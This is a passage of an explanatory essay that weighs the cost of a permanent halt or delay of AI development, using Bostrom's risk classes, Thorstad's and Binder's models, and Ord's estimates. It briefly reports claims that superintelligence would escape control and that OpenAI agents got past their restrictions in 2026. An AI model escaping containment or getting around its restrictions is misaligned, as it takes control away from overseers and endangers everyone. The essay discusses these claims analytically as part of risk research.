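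| Crunch | Humans survive but never reach the posthuman stage | A religious or ecological movement rules the world and stops progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman stage arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | A small group sets the goals of the first superintelligence |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses what people value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on anything unproductive |

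A permanent halt to AI that left people alive would usually be what Bostrom calls a "crunch". One of the causes he lists is "technological arrest", meaning that the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult technically. A lasting ban falls under another, a static world government or social order, and a failed recovery from collapse may fall under resource depletion.

Later in the same paper he uses "technological arrest" more loosely, for any failure to develop a technological civilisation. He counts such a failure as an existential disaster, so he concludes that humanity cannot avoid existential disaster without technology. That conclusion is true by definition and doesn't show that people in a less technological world would have bad lives. He also considers crunches much less likely than bangs, and wants a closer look at them only if development slows substantially.

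The 2013 paper has new classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", where its productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. It can take three forms:

- *Unrecovered collapse:* society loses much of its economic and technical capability and never regains it.
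- *Plateauing:* progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity.
- *Recurrent collapse:* civilisation rebuilds and collapses again and again until humanity dies out.

Bostrom expects survivors to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse, so a prediction of unrecovered collapse needs to explain why they wouldn't. One possible explanation he gives is a discovery, like the black balls in his Vulnerable World Hypothesis, that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation and that nobody can erase. A recurrent collapse needs a cause that is strong enough to end civilisation but too weak to end humanity, and that can return each time despite what earlier societies learned. The longer the cycle continues, the more likely it is to end in either extinction or lasting recovery.

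A world without transformative AI need not be stagnant in this sense, because a mature civilisation doesn't have to use every technology, as long as it could quickly develop and deploy one if it chose to. A society might therefore count as mature if it had cured most diseases, settled other planets and learned how to build superintelligence, but declined to build it. It would not have the same choice if it had banned the research early.

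### Why the lost future counts for so much

Bostrom's ranking depends on the premise that most of the value humanity could create lies in a long, technologically mature future. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up across people, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 lives.

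*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

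Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters far more than haste, although these numbers seem to favour haste. A delay loses only the value that would have been created in that time, whereas a failure loses everything. His comparison between risk and delay assumes that the settled future lasts a billion years, so that one percentage point of it is worth ten million years. On the same assumption, a collapse that set AI back by 500 years would, apart from the deaths, be as bad as an increase of 0.00005 percentage points in existential risk. Even a slight chance that survivors never recovered would matter far more than the delay. Many writers therefore use "astronomical waste" to mean a failure to expand into space at all, as the forum page *Astronomical waste* points out, although Bostrom's paper used the phrase for the loss from delay.

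Kurzweil also thinks the loss would be vast. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expects intelligence that began on Earth to spread through the universe, and he hopes that people alive today will survive long enough to have their lives greatly extended. He has more reason to hurry than a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally, because someone who hopes to escape death from old age would not survive a delay of ten million years.

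### People who reject the premise

Some philosophers don't count possible future lives in this way. Bostrom cites James Lenman, who argues that it matters little when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon. Robert Adams bases his concern for the future on loyalty to a shared human project, which includes fairer societies, scientific knowledge, art, and the lives of children and grandchildren. Bostrom thinks Adams's view gives people a strong reason to prevent existential catastrophe. It seems to give them a weaker reason to regret a halt to AI, because most of that project could continue without AI. A regime that suppressed all free inquiry would damage the project badly, but a treaty that closed a few dozen data centres might hardly affect it.

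Another objection to the ranking comes from *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, which asks why Bostrom writes so little about genocide in his philosophy, since its perpetrators also want to change humanity permanently by removing some people from it. In 2002 he classed genocide as a local disaster. He called the world wars tragic for those affected but "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. That may be correct about the very long run, but it is a poor guide to decisions that will also determine how many people die this century.

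Coefficient Giving defines catastrophic risk broadly, to include outcomes ranging from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation or extinction. A long halt in AI development that kept billions of people poor could count as a catastrophe under this definition, even if humanity never left the Earth.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, grants that future lives matter and disputes the arithmetic. The forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains his argument. In a simple version, each century has value *v* and humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out in every century. The expected value of the future is

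*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20 per cent, the future is worth 4*v*. Removing this century's risk would raise that to 5*v*, a gain of one century's value. The gain is the same for any *r*, because humanity will probably not last long anyway if the risk is high, and there is little risk to remove if it is low.

The result changes if humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk later. If the chance of extinction is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later century, the future is worth 800*v*, and removing this century's risk adds 200*v*. The value of each century might also grow, but according to the summary, this makes little difference at current estimates of risk unless the growth is fast and most of the risk goes away.

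Thorstad's criticism therefore means that anyone who says the stakes are astronomical has to explain what will make humanity so safe. Bostrom mentions space colonies, running out of dangerous discoveries to make, and advice from superintelligent machines. A permanent halt to AI development would be an enormous loss if AI alone could end the time of perils, but a much smaller one if nothing could, since humanity would then probably die out before long with or without AI.

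### The cost of waiting for people alive now

A "person-affecting" view gives priority to people who already exist or will exist whatever anyone decides. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this view, sudden extinction would shorten six billion lives by an average of about 40 years, a terrible disaster but comparable with world poverty or disease. However, if some of those people might live to enjoy advanced technology, how soon it arrived would also matter a great deal. In 2002 he wrote that, by the standards of people alive then, even a smooth transition eighty years later could count as an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead.

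Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up this view in detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people already die every day. People now have an average of roughly 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and with it a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

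(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97 per cent.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it applies directly to a permanent halt, which on these assumptions would be an enormous loss for people alive today. But the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. An average also leaves out how much people dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, and when he allows for this aversion, the best launch date moves later.

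The best delay also depends on how quickly AI becomes safer. Suppose AI launched today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best delay is then a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. In most of his cases the best delay is shorter than ten years, so a century spent recovering from a collapse would be far too long by this standard.

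Bostrom also considers how a deliberate pause might go wrong. Governments might keep extending a short moratorium until it became a permanent ban, and he thinks a tightly enforced worldwide agreement would make this more likely, because nobody could continue the work elsewhere. AI just short of human level might also help people make bioweapons, which would make a long pause at that stage more dangerous.

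In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied in the paper's online discussion that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, but that it may be one component of a better view. In his preface to the online version, Bostrom says he originally planned to also analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left that for later work.

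### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, so it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a transition risk, comes with a particular change, such as the first launch of a superintelligence, and preparation may reduce it. An engineered pandemic is mostly a state risk, because the danger continues every year until defences improve enough.

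A model by Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs one kind of risk against the other. Let *h* be the yearly rate of extinction from other causes, and *p* the chance that superintelligence causes extinction if somebody launches it after *t* years. A successful launch is assumed to end the other dangers. Humanity's chance of surviving both is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*).

If safety work reduces *p* at a steady yearly rate *s*, waiting is worthwhile until the benefit of a further delay, *sp*, equals the expected loss from it, *h*(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* = *h*/(*h* + *s*). With Binder's example of 0.1 per cent for *h* and 10 per cent for *s*, humanity should wait until the AI risk is about 1 per cent. Bostrom's formula for living people has much the same structure, but it replaces the extinction rate *h* with an assumed death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which he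 chose to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. This substitution is the main reason the acceptable risk under his formula is 19 per cent with similar safety progress.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that an engineered pandemic destroys humanity's future. Suppose also that launching AI today would carry a 10 per cent chance of the same result, and that this chance falls at a rate of 5 per cent a year.

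| Delay | Pandemic risk while waiting | AI risk at launch | Chance of avoiding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 90.0% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| 20 years | 2.0% | 3.7% | 94.4% |
| 33 years | 3.2% | 1.9% | 94.9% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 0.8% | 94.3% |
| 105 years | 10.0% | 0.05% | 90.0% |

Delaying transformative AI by about 33 years gives the best chance of survival. At 105 years, the added pandemic risk cancels the gain from safer AI, so a longer delay is worse than none. If the pandemic risk were above about 0.56 per cent a year, even a short delay would lower the chance of survival. AI tools that helped terrorists could push the risk towards that level, while DNA screening and better vaccines would make waiting safer.

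The case assumes that AI, once launched safely, protects people from pandemics. If it didn't, people would face the same pandemic risk with or without a delay, so that risk would be no reason to hurry. The case also assumes that researchers use the delay to make AI safer. If they make no progress, each year of delay only adds pandemic risk.

Binder points out that a government worried about its own survival will accept more danger than is best for humanity. If it thought it had a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, and safety was improving at 10 per cent a year, it would launch the AI once the risk from it fell to 9 per cent. Sharing safety techniques could backfire if it reduced the risk enough for such a government to launch, but not enough to make the launch wise for everyone else.

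### If superintelligence would kill everyone

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence would almost certainly escape control and kill everyone. They want a worldwide treaty banning advanced AI. Bostrom reports that the treaty would have no end date but that they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps with help from people genetically engineered for very high intelligence.

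Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore value a technologically mature future as highly as Bostrom does. They disagree with him mainly about the step risk. If that risk began at 95 per cent in the pandemic case and everything else stayed the same, the best delay would be about 78 years, or longer if safety research progressed more slowly.

A collapse would not be a desirable way to halt AI development, even for someone who shares their view that a halt could save every life on Earth. It would certainly kill a huge number of people to prevent a disaster that many experts think unlikely. Waiting helps in Binder's model because researchers use the time to make AI safer, but after a collapse hardly anyone would be doing that research, and hunger, war and any surviving pathogen would increase the other dangers. If Rodriguez is right, survivors would probably rebuild, and could then build the same dangerous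 AI with less knowledge of how to control it and perhaps worse governments.

A treaty could stop the largest training runs while hospitals, farms and safety research carried on. Governments could also end the treaty if the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared, but nobody could call off a collapse. Bostrom allows that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. Nobody knows that AI is certain to cause a worse catastrophe, and a person who acted on that belief could not undo the harm if it were mistaken.

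### Defences before dangers

Bostrom's favoured policy for a vulnerable world is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he called "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper. He doubted that anyone could enforce a perfect ban on a technology with great commercial potential, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and to delay the development of biological weapons for as long as possible.

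The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them eventually do. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk but, if people survive it, would protect them from advanced nanotechnology, which would otherwise carry a 5 per cent risk. The total risk is 10 per cent if superintelligence comes first, but 14.5 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) if nanotechnology does, because people then face both risks. Bostrom used this kind of reasoning in 2002 to argue for getting superintelligence early. It is less persuasive for engineered pathogens, because AI that helps biologists, including malicious ones, is arriving before any AI that could protect everyone from such pathogens.

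It can also be hard to tell in advance which research is protective. Bostrom describes Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones, and they soon published the work. A funding agency that favoured harmless research might well have supported the project. Masks, air filters and early-warning systems are safer choices because they work against many diseases and developing them doesn't teach anyone how to make a pathogen.

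Bostrom now recommends moving quickly until developers could build AGI, then perhaps pausing before they fully deploy it. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the real system. This plan depends on keeping the system contained during the pause. OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions at least twice in 2026, so it is doubtful that developers can yet rely on containing a much more capable system.

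### Ord's estimates and the problem of counting twice

The best-known estimates of existential risk come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). They cover the century after publication and include permanent collapse as well as extinction.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human activities | 1 in 30 |
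| Other foreseen human activities | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total, including smaller risks | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. He wrote the book before covid-19 and before chatbots were widely used, so the table shows what he thought then. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He described both good and bad developments in pandemics and AI, but did not give new estimates.

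Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is equivalent to about 0.034 per cent a year. Using that rate in the pandemic case would lengthen the best delay from 33 years to about 54.

A permanent halt would remove the one-in-ten risk from AI, but the other risks would continue. Taking AI out of Ord's total leaves a risk of about 7.4 per cent a century. If that rate stayed constant, a world without AI would reach a cumulative risk of one in six after about 240 years, and that risk would keep rising. A world that survived the arrival of AI might or might not be much safer after the first century. As in Thorstad's argument, the comparison depends on whether AI would end the other dangers.

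Lists like Ord's can also count the same disaster twice. If a terrorist used an obedient AI model to help make a pathogen, the epidemic would belong under engineered pandemics in Ord's table, because his AI figure covers only unaligned systems. Other lists may have a category labelled only "AI", which could include the same epidemic. Suppose the risk from loss of control is 10 per cent and the risk from engineered pandemics is 3 per cent, of which 1 percentage point involves terrorists using AI. Adding that point to the AI figure as well would give a total of 14 per cent instead of 13. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* separates loss of control from other disasters related to AGI, which makes the overlap easier to find.

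The choice of category has a larger effect on decisions about timing. AI-enabled terrorism looks like a state risk when counted under pandemics, which favors building protective AI sooner, but like a step risk when counted under AI, which favors waiting. An analyst who counts it in both categories will use the same attack to argue for both haste and delay.

It is better to sort these attacks by whether a delay would prevent them. Attacks that existing models make easier would remain possible throughout a delay, so they belong with the state risks. Attacks that require a more capable model are part of the risk of building that model. If a developer released it with open weights, those attacks would become a state risk from then on, because nobody could recall the copies.
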